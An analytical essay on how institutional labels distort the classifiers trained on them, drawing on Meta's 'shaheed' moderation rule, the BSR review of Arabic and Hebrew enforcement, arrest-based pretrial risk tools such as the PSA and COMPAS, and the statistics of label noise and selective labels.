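If a post called someone in the top tier "shaheed", Meta required reviewers to treat it as praise and remove it. The usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. Meta reasoned that the common English translation is "martyr", a word with positive connotations. But it accepted that "shaheed" has several meanings and no direct English equivalent. People use it for someone who dies in an accident, in a war or while performing a religious duty. It is also a first name, and many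 languages besides Arabic have borrowed it. The New Zealand government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch attack.

Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It began reviewing the rule in 2020, could not agree on a replacement, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023.

The Board gave examples of posts that the rule required Meta to remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road that is named after a designated person and has "shaheed" in its name. In another, a human rights defender describes and condemns a government's summary execution of such a person. Reviewers who fully understood either post would still have had to label it as praise.

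In a different example, someone mourns a relative killed in a terrorist attack, calls the relative "shaheed" and condemns the attackers by name. The rule did not forbid this post, because the word refers to the victim. But a hurried reviewer or a classifier might see the word near a terrorist's name, wrongly assume it refers to the terrorist, and remove the post. The Board counted both these mistakes and the removals that correctly applied the rule as "over-enforcement". Better reviewers could reduce the mistakes, but only a new rule could stop the other removals.

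### The dispute over the rule

The Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word alone as a violation. Meta would remove a post calling a designated person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained a signal of violence. The signals were a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to use or carry one, and a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation would be exempt.

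Groups that monitor antisemitism, including CyberWell and Stop Antisemitism Now, objected in submissions to the Board, raising concerns about terrorist propaganda, recruitment, and violence or discrimination against Jewish people. After the opinion appeared, Sacha Roytman Dratwa, head of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, called "shaheed" "an honorific term for murderers" and said the recommendation could give a green light to glorifying murder (JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta’s move to end ban on ‘shaheed’*). His description doesn't fit the word's general use, but the rule applied only to people on Meta's list, and some posts about them certainly use it as praise.

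A minority of the Board also disagreed. Some members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to honour killers, which can encourage recruitment. Others thought Meta should err on the side of safety because so little was known about either the harm or the number of wrongful removals. Some preferred a compromise, allowing the word only after Meta had established that a post was, for example, a news report. Meta warned that this would need much more human review and produce more errors.

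The evidence on both sides was limited. The Board found no research showing that the word causes violence, though it noted individual cases linking a desire for martyrdom to violent acts. It also commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used "shaheed" after Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties. But the researchers could see only posts that were still online. Meta had already removed an unknown number of others, which were the most likely to praise people on its list. The study shows that the word has many ordinary uses, but not what share of the removed posts were harmless.

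The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, supported the Board. In an earlier joint submission, EFF had gone further and argued that automatically removing words such as "shaheed" violates Arabic speakers' right to non-discrimination.

### When the rule changes and the labels stay

Before accepting the Board's proposal, Meta had its staff use the new guidance to label a sample of real posts from places where people often use the word. Meta had originally suggested six signals of violence, including military language and destruction of property, and it wanted to know what it would leave online if it used only the Board's three. It concluded that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech too much, but published no figures. On 2 July 2024 it committed to adopting the new rule in full. The Oversight Board welcomed the decision,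 while SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, called Meta's response vague and criticised it for still keeping its list secret.

Meta's announcement gave no date for reviewers to start using the new rule. When they did, the correct label for the complaint about the road changed from "violating" to "allowed", although the complaint's text and meaning stayed the same. An archive of earlier decisions would still contain similar posts with the old label, which would have been correct when reviewers applied it.

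Labels applied under an old rule can keep influencing a model after the rule changes. Suppose an archive contains 9,000 harmless posts that call a designated person "shaheed", all labelled "violating" under the old rule. Reviewers then add 1,000 similar posts labelled "allowed". A model that learns how often each label goes with such posts will estimate a 90% probability of a violation. After another 8,000 posts labelled "allowed", the estimate is still 50%. If the developers relabel or delete the old examples, it falls to zero at once.

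Automatic removal could slow the correction further. If the old model removes a post without human review, no reviewer gives that post a new label unless the user appeals. Meta does send reviewers posts that its classifiers handle badly, which should help if it recognises these removals as mistakes. But it has not said whether it relabelled its old "shaheed" decisions or retrained the classifiers that had learned from them. The way Meta trains its systems therefore creates a risk that the old rule still influences them, but nobody outside the company has shown that it does.

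Matching systems can have the same problem, because a banned image stays banned until someone removes its hash. GIFCT lets members withdraw hashes when the context changes. GIFCT (2025) reports that members reviewed earlier submissions during 2024 and deleted enough for the total to fall slightly. Deleting a hash ends its effect on future matches, whereas removing a label's effect from a trained classifier requires retraining.

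Ordinary accuracy checks might miss the problem. Meta told the Board that it measured accuracy across its whole policy on dangerous organisations, so a classifier could score well overall and still do badly on "shaheed". Meta has since begun measuring accuracy for separate types of violation, but does not plan to publish results by language or region.

### Arabic and Hebrew

Meta had already received evidence that its moderation treated Arabic and Hebrew speakers differently. At the Oversight Board's request, it commissioned a review of its conduct during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR, which had also assessed GIFCT, published the review in September 2022. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, even after adjusting for the number of speakers. Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating posts before any user reported them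 at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew, and Meta left more violating posts online in Hebrew.

BSR said the difference in flagging arose largely because Meta's policies incorporated US legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organisations and because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contract moderators shortly before the crisis. In both languages, Meta removed some posts it should have left up and left up others it should have removed. For example, it wrongly removed some Israelis' posts and left up some praise of Hamas.

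BSR had no data on how many posts in each language broke the rules, so it could not say what the correct removal rates would have been. Part of the difference in flagging may reflect a difference in violations. BSR also defined over-enforcement as removals and penalties that were mistakes under Meta's policies. By that definition, removing the complaint about the road would have counted as correct, so BSR's finding does not include the harm caused by the "shaheed" rule itself.

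BSR noted that governments' terrorist designations focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim, so a policy built on those designations is more likely to affect Palestinians and other Arabic speakers. Hamas governed Gaza, and Meta's rule against praising designated groups made no exception for their work in government. A Gazan could therefore break the rule by praising Hamas for running a clinic well, though Israelis could freely praise their own government in the same way. Civil society groups also told BSR that some violent Israeli extremist groups were missing from Meta's list of designated groups. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias and described these effects as unintentional.

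The list also contributed to a clear mistake. A contractor's employee, working from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, and Meta hid it from search results. People were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites.

BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Reviewers who did not know the dialect or its context had made mistakes, and the training data, which came from their decisions, probably contained those mistakes. If so, the classifiers would have learned the reviewers' factual errors along with Meta's disputed rule.

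Meta has since addressed one possible source of those errors. Since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect, according to Meta (2025). It expects this to reduce mistakes but has published no error rates for before and after the change. The change does not affect who is on the list. In the same update, Meta said it had abandoned work on tracking hate speech by the group it attacks. BSR had recommended such tracking because Meta recorded only the "tier" of hate speech in 2021, and so could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased during the crisis.

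## "High-risk defendant": arrest recorded in place of offence

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In many courts the judge sees a score from a risk assessment tool, which uses the defendant's age and record to estimate what will happen if the court releases them. Petis (2026), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 23 states besides Hawaii that use such tools before trial. The tools usually predict a new arrest, though people often describe them as predicting crime.

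### What the tools predict

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from the records of past defendants. The tool assigns points for nine factors, such as age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates, and uses them to predict three outcomes. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts that use the tool, defines each outcome. A "failure to appear" is a missed hearing that leads the court to issue a warrant or take similar action. A "new criminal arrest" is any arrest during pretrial release, even if the police only issue a citation. A "new violent criminal arrest" is an arrest for a violent offence. Judges see a score from 1 to 6 for missed hearings, another for new arrests, and a yes-or-no "violence flag".

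The names of these outcomes have changed. In the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the nine factors predicted whether a defendant "will commit new criminal activity". The current name is more accurate, because people commit crimes without being caught and the police sometimes arrest the wrong person.

California law still describes the risk in terms of offences. The state requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. Under the statute, which Sacramento County Probation (2022) quotes, validation includes measuring how well a tool assesses the risk from "the commission of a new criminal offense". But Sacramento was validating the PSA, which predicts arrests.

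Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, also described its score as predicting offences but tested it against arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* quotes the company's practitioners' guide, which says the score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years. When Northpointe tested the tool in 2009, it counted "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". Some other tools predict a new conviction. That excludes arrests that didn't end in conviction, but some of those arrests were of guilty people whose cases prosecutors dropped.

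### From an offence to a label

Suppose a man on pretrial release punches his neighbour. The neighbour first decides whether to call the police. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey estimates that victims reported about two in five violent incidents in 2019. The police then decide how much effort to spend on the case, and the neighbour decides whether to cooperate. In the paper's data, 54% of the simple assaults known to police in Nashville led to an arrest, compared with 26% in Memphis. If victims in both cities reported assaults at the national rate, the punch would have about a 22% chance of producing a "new arrest" label in Nashville and about a 10% chance in Memphis.

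A defendant who commits an offence but isn't arrested for it gets the same label as someone who hurt nobody. An offence that nobody reports or solves therefore counts as good behaviour by default. This default works in the opposite direction from the one for men killed in airstrikes.

If the police do arrest him, someone has to decide whether the charge is "violent". New Mexico Courts' *New Mexico Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2023) lists the state's offences that involve causing or attempting physical injury. Some statutes cover violent conduct in some subsections and non-violent conduct in others, and the record may omit the subsection. New Mexico then applies a written default, which counts assault as violent and aggravated burglary as non-violent. For assault by a prisoner, the court's data system doesn't list the subsections, so the default applies to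 every case.

The punch would probably be a battery, which is violent under New Mexico's list. But ProPublica used the FBI's category of violent crime in its study of COMPAS. That category covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault, so a punch that caused no serious injury would not count. The two lists would give the punch different labels even if everyone had watched a video of the incident. CPOC, the association of California's chief probation officers, tells PSA users that they may not substitute a definition from state law or local policy. This keeps the labels consistent with the research behind the tool, but a court might have good reasons to care about a different set of offences.

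An arrest also has to be recorded in the right person's file. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. In New Mexico, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, found that missing jail release logs affected at least 40.5% of cases. Some of the logs they received were handwritten or badly scanned. They limited their main analysis to two of six judicial districts, where they compared the court administration's labels with their own reading of the records. The two sets of labels agreed on new violent activity in 95.7% of cases. Only about 6% of the cases had any new violence on record, so the 4.3% in dispute could change a large share of the violent labels. Better record-keeping could fix these factual errors.

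Nobody knows whether defendants whom the judge keeps in jail would have missed a hearing or committed a crime if released, so they have no comparable label. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier judges' decisions have therefore filtered the dataset.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica, a US news organisation, compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

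Northpointe replied that COMPAS was equally predictive for both groups, and ProPublica's figures supported this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Researchers call this property predictive parity. Calibration is stricter, requiring people with the same score to have the same re-arrest rate whatever their group.

Both sides could be right because the groups had different re-arrest rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. Let *p* be a group's re-arrest rate, *v* the share of its higher-risk members who are re-arrested, and *s* the share of its re-arrested members whom the tool had rated higher-risk. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had rated higher-risk, is then

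*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If *v* and *s* are the same for two groups, the group with the larger *p* must have the higher false positive rate. An imperfect tool therefore cannot equalize *v*, *s* and the false positive rate for two groups whose re-arrest rates differ.

But *p* measures arrests. If police detect a larger share of one group's offences, then *p*, *v* and *s* may all differ from what they would be in a complete record of offending. Neither side addressed this in its statistics, because both used re-arrest to measure reoffending. In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica said it tracked how many defendants were "arrested again", and in the next sentence said that about 60% of the higher-risk group "went on to commit new crimes".

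In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified another, simpler mistake in ProPublica's data. As Bao and colleagues explain, ProPublica applied a two-year cutoff to people who were not re-arrested but not to those who were, which inflated the re-arrest rate. The false positive rates of 45% and 23% should not change when this mistake is corrected, since they depend only on people without a new arrest.

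### Does the chance of arrest depend on race?

Police have wide discretion over drug and traffic offences, and Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them. Researchers have therefore often preferred to test tools against arrests for violent crime alone. Three main arguments support treating these arrests as the least biased record available. Police have less discretion when someone has been robbed or badly hurt. The racial composition of violent offenders, as described by victims in surveys, roughly matches that of people arrested. Earlier studies of crimes known to police found that Black violent offenders were, if anything, less likely than White ones to be arrested.

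Fogliato and colleagues tested this using the National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police agencies send the FBI details of each crime they know about, including descriptions of the victim and offender. They used records from 2007 to 2016 from the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through the system in 2014. They kept the nearly 3.5 million incidents that had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

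| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for robbery and both kinds of assault. For murder and rape the differences were small.

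Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where police made arrests in about a quarter of simple assaults, 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, where police made arrests in about half, 57% were. Within each city, Black and White offenders had similar chances of arrest. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

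The researchers suggest two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders, whose victims are mostly Black too. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute. The data are not sufficient to distinguish these explanations.

Fogliato and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an arrest while holding the others constant. The factors included the victim's age, sex and race, any weapon or injury, and the size of the police force. The odds of arrest for robbery were about 27% higher for White offenders. For assaults the difference was at most 4%, and for murder and rape it was not statistically significant. But the estimated effect of race changed when they reweighted the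 data to emphasize different kinds of incident. Being White was generally associated with a higher chance of arrest when the victim was White, but the association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. They concluded that their model was too simple to support any causal claim about race.

These findings show no sign that police in these states were generally quicker to arrest Black people for violent offences they had committed, so part of the case for using violent arrests still holds. But the findings undermine the assumption that arrests are a representative sample of violent crimes. A tool trained on arrests from both Tennessee cities would tend to underestimate the risk from people like those who commit assaults in Memphis. It would also tend to underestimate the risk from rapists, because police arrest so few of them.

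A developer who assumed that arrest records always exaggerate Black offending, and adjusted every label accordingly, might reduce the error for drug offences but could increase it for assault and robbery. A general score such as COMPAS's counts both kinds of arrest, so no single correction would suit it.

However, the study measures how often offences known to police led to an arrest, and it has to treat the person arrested as the offender, so it cannot show how often police arrest innocent people or whether that differs by race. It also covers only 16 states and records most Hispanic people as White.

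Arrests also affect a tool's inputs. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that "Black men were arrested all the time for trivial things". Mayson could infer little about a Black man there from three past arrests, but she thought the same record suggested that a White man was really bad news. A tool that counts prior arrests would give both men the same points.

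### Recent validations

Newer studies still use arrests or charges to measure new offences. In a January 2025 report, Policy Research validated the PSA for Pennington County, South Dakota, against missed hearings and new arrests in 4,570 cases. In a New Mexico study published in December 2025, Severson and colleagues counted any new arrest or criminal charge in 10,872 felony cases. Defendants had no new arrest or charge in 82.0% of cases in one of the study's two districts and 75.9% in the other. Defendants in the second district may have committed more offences, or police there may have caught more of those who did.

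Severson and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome above one who did not. Random ranking would score 0.5. The PSA scored 0.713 for missed hearings and 0.678 for new arrests or charges, but its violence flag scored only 0.584. The researchers could not check whether the tool worked equally well across racial groups because 64.6% of the records lacked race or ethnicity. This gap is serious because Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* had found that the flag performed poorly for Black defendants in the state's largest county.

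### What counts as "high"

Someone has to choose the cutoff for calling a defendant high-risk, even if arrest can be predicted perfectly. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted medium scores as higher-risk because, according to Northpointe's guide, they drew more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. With that cutoff, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated higher-risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, they were three times as likely.

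"High-risk" covers very different probabilities of re-arrest. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance for people with this label ranged from 10% to 42% depending on the tool. Even the same score can correspond to different outcomes. In Kentucky, 26% of people with the highest PSA scores were re-arrested, while in New Mexico about 40% of those with the top score for new criminal activity had a new arrest or charge. The New Mexico sample contained only felony cases, which may explain some of the difference. In both places, most people at the top of the scale had no new arrest on record.

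Local officials also decide what follows from a score. Each place that adopts the PSA writes a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions such as supervision. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore face different conditions in different counties. Under the PSA's guidelines, courts should never use it to recommend detention. But when Cook County, Illinois, adopted the tool in 2015, the county's rules recommended detention for people with the highest scores.

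### What risk justifies detention

Researchers could reduce the proxy problem by finding out more about who actually offends, for example by asking defendants in confidence. Better data would not settle which offences, at what probability, justify jailing someone no court has convicted, because that dispute is about definitions and values.

According to Bao and colleagues, US case law accepts few reasons for pretrial detention besides preventing flight and violent crime. The recorded outcomes are much broader. "Failure to appear" covers a defendant who flees the state and one who can't get time off work or find a ride to court. "New criminal arrest" includes both a shooting and a citation for shoplifting. A court that wants to prevent flight or violence would need different labels, and reminders or help with transport might prevent many of the missed hearings.

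The violence flag is closer to the legal standard, but courts that use it still face a hard choice. Severson and colleagues found new violence on record for 12.7% of the 1,388 people with a flag and 4.7% of those without one. If these records were complete, jailing everyone with a flag would have stopped about 176 people from committing violence, but it would also have jailed about 1,212 who would not have committed any. It would have missed about seven in ten of those who went on to commit violence, because they had no flag. Severson and colleagues recommend that courts decide explicitly how much of each kind of error they will tolerate.

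Recent policy has mostly moved towards stricter release rules, though not always towards risk scores. In August 2025 the White House threatened to withdraw federal funding from places that allow release without cash bail, according to Reason's *Bail Reform Faces Backlash as Policymakers Move To Require Cash Bond*. Cash bail makes release depend on whether a defendant can pay. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model state laws, describes an Oklahoma bill, SB1618, that requires courts to use validated risk tools and document any departure from them. Under such a rule, judges have to explain their decisions only when they depart from the score, for example because they think an arrest record is misleading.

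The Marshall Project (2026) reports that Texas state representative Joe Moody objected in 2025 to automatic detention without bail. He said it can keep people locked up for months on an allegation alone, which he called "wrong and immoral". His objection also applies to the labels. A new arrest is only an allegation, but the tools record it as the bad outcome whether or not a court later convicts.

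## What a classifier learns from these labels

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, usually after giving each case a probability. When developers train one on an institution's records, it estimates how likely the institution is to apply its label to a case. That probability can be very different from the chance that a man is a fighter or that a defendant will commit a crime.

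Suppose 100 files contain the same recorded facts, and the institution labelled 70 of them "militant". The model receives the same input for each file, so it gives them all the same prediction, *q*. Training chooses the *q* with the smallest penalty for error. A common penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the label, counting "militant" as 1 and "civilian" as 0. If *p* is the share of files labelled "militant", the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* = *p*, or 0.7 in this example. The logarithmic penalty that most classifiers use gives the same answer. With enough records and a flexible enough model, the prediction for any combination of facts is the share of files with those facts that the institution labelled "militant".

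### An equation for the label

Let *L* be 1 if a case has the label and 0 if it does not. Let *Y* be 1 if the case really belongs in the category under some stated definition. (This is the construct, which Guerdan and colleagues write as *Y*\*.) Every case is either true or false, so a case can receive the label in only two ways, and adding them gives

P(*L* = 1 | *x*) = *a*(*x*) · P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) + *b*(*x*) · (1 − P(*Y* = 1 | *x*)).

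Among cases with facts *x*, P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) is the share that are true. The institution labels a fraction *a*(*x*) of these true cases and a fraction *b*(*x*) of the false ones. The first product is therefore the share of cases that are true and labelled, and the second is the share that are false but still labelled. If the label is "arrested again", *a* is the chance that someone who commits an offence is arrested, and *b* is the chance that someone who commits none is arrested.

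*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this equation for labels flipped at random. The equation also covers labels changed by a deliberate rule, although the paper calls the flips "noise". If a rule requires staff to label a certain kind of false case as true, *b* is 1 for those cases.

The equation can also be written as P(*L* = 1 | *x*) = *b*(*x*) + (*a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)) · P(*Y* = 1 | *x*). The difference between *a* and *b* therefore determines how informative a label is about the construct.

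### Constant error rates

In the easiest case, *a* and *b* are the same for everyone and *a* is larger. Suppose an institution labels 60% of true cases and 10% of false ones. Its model would give 15% to a person whose true probability is 10%, and 55% to one whose true probability is 90%. These scores are wrong but still rank people correctly, so an agency could use the model to find its 50 riskiest cases. An agency that acted only on scores above 60% would never act, because no score could be that high.

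In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) considers a simpler case where the same small share of each class has the wrong label. This moves the model's odds towards even. If the share is 10%, a true probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 86%, or about 6 to 1. A cutoff at even odds, which is right when both kinds of mistake are equally serious, still works. Developers need to adjust any other cutoff, but they won't if they don't suspect that some labels are wrong.

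Menon and colleagues show that the order can be preserved even if error rates vary, as long as errors are most common in borderline cases and some technical conditions hold. They consider the assumption about borderline cases reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on difficult examples. It is less plausible for institutional counting rules, because what triggers them has little to do with how borderline a case is. A default rule applies where evidence is missing, and a deeming rule applies where a particular word appears.

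### Error rates that depend on the case

When *a* and *b* vary with the facts, the model learns the institution's practices along with the construct. In the earlier Tennessee example, an assault had about a 22% chance of leading to an arrest in Nashville and a 10% chance in Memphis. Assume for simplicity that police never arrest innocent people, so *b* is zero. If a Nashville defendant has a 30% chance of committing an assault and a Memphis defendant has a 50% chance, a model that accurately estimates the chance of arrest would give them 6.6% and 5%. It would therefore rank the Nashville defendant as the greater risk, even though he is less likely to commit an assault.

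A similar difference appears in real medical data. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the US model that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Among patients outside the extra-care programme, the cost measure correctly identified 61% of those in need and wrongly flagged 37% of the rest. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 87% and 64%. Enrolled patients probably receive closer supervision, which raises their costs whether or not they are very ill.

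If those averages applied to every patient, an enrolled patient who was certainly not in need would have a 64% chance of the "high-cost" label, compared with 61% for an unenrolled patient who certainly was in need. Ranking patients by their chance of the label would put the healthier one first, and no cutoff could change that order.

### Labels that carry no information

If *a* equals *b*, the construct drops out of the equation, leaving P(*L* = 1 | *x*) = *b*(*x*). The institution then labels true and false cases at the same rate, so the label gives no information about which cases are true.

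Default rules and deeming rules can both have this effect. In the invented example of 100 deaths, the default rule records all 45 unidentified men as militants, whether or not they fought, so *a* and *b* are both 1. The rule that counts only identified fighters makes both 0. If reviewers followed Meta's old "shaheed" rule, it also made both 1 for the posts it covered, because they had to label even complaints about roads as praise.

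More data does not help here, because a million more unidentified men, all labelled "militant", would make it possible to estimate *b* precisely but not to tell which of them fought. Menon and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorems by assuming that *a* is larger than *b* everywhere. The labels may still be informative elsewhere in the same dataset. In the example of 100 deaths, the labels separate men from women and children, and the men are more likely to have fought.

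### Why the records cannot reveal the error rates

Developers could correct the model's output if they knew *a* and *b*. But the labelled data provide only the left-hand side of the equation, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. Suppose the institution labels 30% of the cases with certain facts. All of these explanations fit:

| Share of cases that are true | True cases labelled (*a*) | False cases labelled (*b*) | Cases with the label |
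|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 10% | 30% |

Each explanation predicts exactly the same labels, so no test on the institution's records could favour one over another. To choose between them, developers need outside knowledge, such as a group of cases they know to be true or several independent measurements of the same cases.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, simulated what can happen when developers ignore this problem. They used US census records labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. They then imagined a developer who uses income as a proxy for something else, such as the income a person's skills deserve. To represent what the developer wanted to measure, they relabelled randomly chosen lower-earning women as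 positive until women had the same rate of positive labels as men.

A program started with ten labelled records and chose up to 200 more to label, partly to make the model fairer to both sexes. The model was less accurate for men when measured against the income labels, and this gap narrowed as the program collected more data. Measured against the simulated construct, the model was less accurate for women and the gap grew. A developer who saw only the income labels would have tried to help men, the wrong group, and thought the effort was working.

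Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,471 tweets labelled for offensive language. To represent a worst case, they used the label for each tweet from the annotator whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. These experiments show that more data can hide a growing problem, but they don't show how often this happens.

### A classifier for the hundred deaths

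A hypothetical developer trains a classifier on many records with the same proportions as the 100 deaths, using only sex and age as inputs, and tests it on another 100. The classifier classifies a person as a militant if the predicted probability is above 50%. The results depend on which labels the developer uses.

| Training labels | Learned probability for an adult man | Accuracy on those labels | Accuracy against the supposed truth |
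|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Named-only rule | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Three-way rule, leaving out the "unknown" cases | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Supposed truth | 71% | 75% | 75% |

Under the default rule, "adult male" predicts the label perfectly, so the classifier makes no mistakes on the test. Measured against the assumed truth, it is 75% accurate because it calls 25 of the 40 civilians militants. Calling all 100 people militants would be 60% accurate.

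Leaving out the "unknown" cases does not help, because the only men who remain are identified fighters. The classifier still learns that every man is a militant and scores 100% on the test cases. Under the named-only rule, fewer than half of the men are labeled militants, so the classifier predicts that nobody is a militant.

The last row shows that bad labels are only part of the problem. Even with true labels, a classifier given only sex and age would label every man a militant, though with a probability of 71% rather than 100%. Better inputs could improve that model. If fighters were more likely to carry weapons, for example, it could learn to use data on who was armed. The same data would not help the model trained on the default rule, since sex and age already predict its labels perfectly.

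Classifiers are usually judged by their agreement with the test labels, a standard that Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the "label-matching conception of accuracy". Applying this standard requires no knowledge of the subject, but the default-rule classifier would count as flawless under it.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues describe the "Oracle Test", which other researchers devised for child welfare tools. Developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly, then list the concerns that remain. The default-rule classifier is such a model, and the remaining concern is the 25 civilians. Guerdan and colleagues explain this by separating measurement, the choice of a proxy, from prediction, which estimates the proxy from the inputs and is the only part that held-out data can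 test.

### How earlier decisions affect the labels

Guerdan and colleagues also explain how training labels come to differ from the construct. They draw a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, linking the recorded facts, other information that only the human decision-maker has, the decision, the construct and the recorded outcome. From it they derive five sources of "target variable bias":

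- **Outcome measurement error:** the recorded outcome differs systematically from the construct, as arrests differ from offences.
- **Intervention effects:** the decision changes the outcome, for example when treatment saves a patient.
- **Selective labels:** the outcome becomes visible only after one of the possible decisions.
- **Selection bias:** decision-makers treated some kinds of people differently, so the records contain too many of some groups and too few of others.
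- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise only when the decision the model is supposed to inform also affects the outcome. If annotators judge whether a comment is toxic, for example, only measurement error applies. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people use predictions to make decisions. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label was the same as the construct, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

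Tal gives an example of an intervention effect. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at greatest risk. One model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma was dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The deaths were recorded correctly, but the records showed only who died under the care that patients actually received, and doctors wanted to know who would die if all patients received the same care.

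### People without labels

Casualty records have labels only for people the army struck. Operators chose those people because they looked suspicious, so the records are a poor sample of the population a targeting system would search. In the invented example, 60 of the 85 men who died were fighters. Suppose the army applies its classifier to a district with 10,000 men, of whom 200, or 2%, are fighters. The model trained on the default rule would give every man a 100% probability of being a fighter. Even the model trained on true labels would give each man a 71% probability.

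Lenders have the same difficulty, which they call "reject inference". As Hand explains, a bank learns whether the customers it accepted repay their loans, but never learns what the rejected applicants would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only applicants with *x* = 1, all of whom have good outcomes. Training on their records alone raises the model's confidence to the highest level the model allows, because those records contain no bad outcomes.

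*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing label. One exists for everyone but is hidden for some people, and the other exists only for people the institution selected. A man who was never attacked either belongs to an armed group or doesn't, and an investigator might discover which. A rejected loan applicant has no repayment or default to record, because the loan was never made.

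Statistical methods can fill some of these gaps, but only with strong assumptions. If judges, for example, notice things about a defendant that the file omits, the data can generally narrow the estimate of a model's performance only to a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for certain measures of error. An exact figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision was unrelated to the outcome, and that each kind of person had some chance of receiving a label. The second assumption fails for a pattern of behaviour that never led to a strike.

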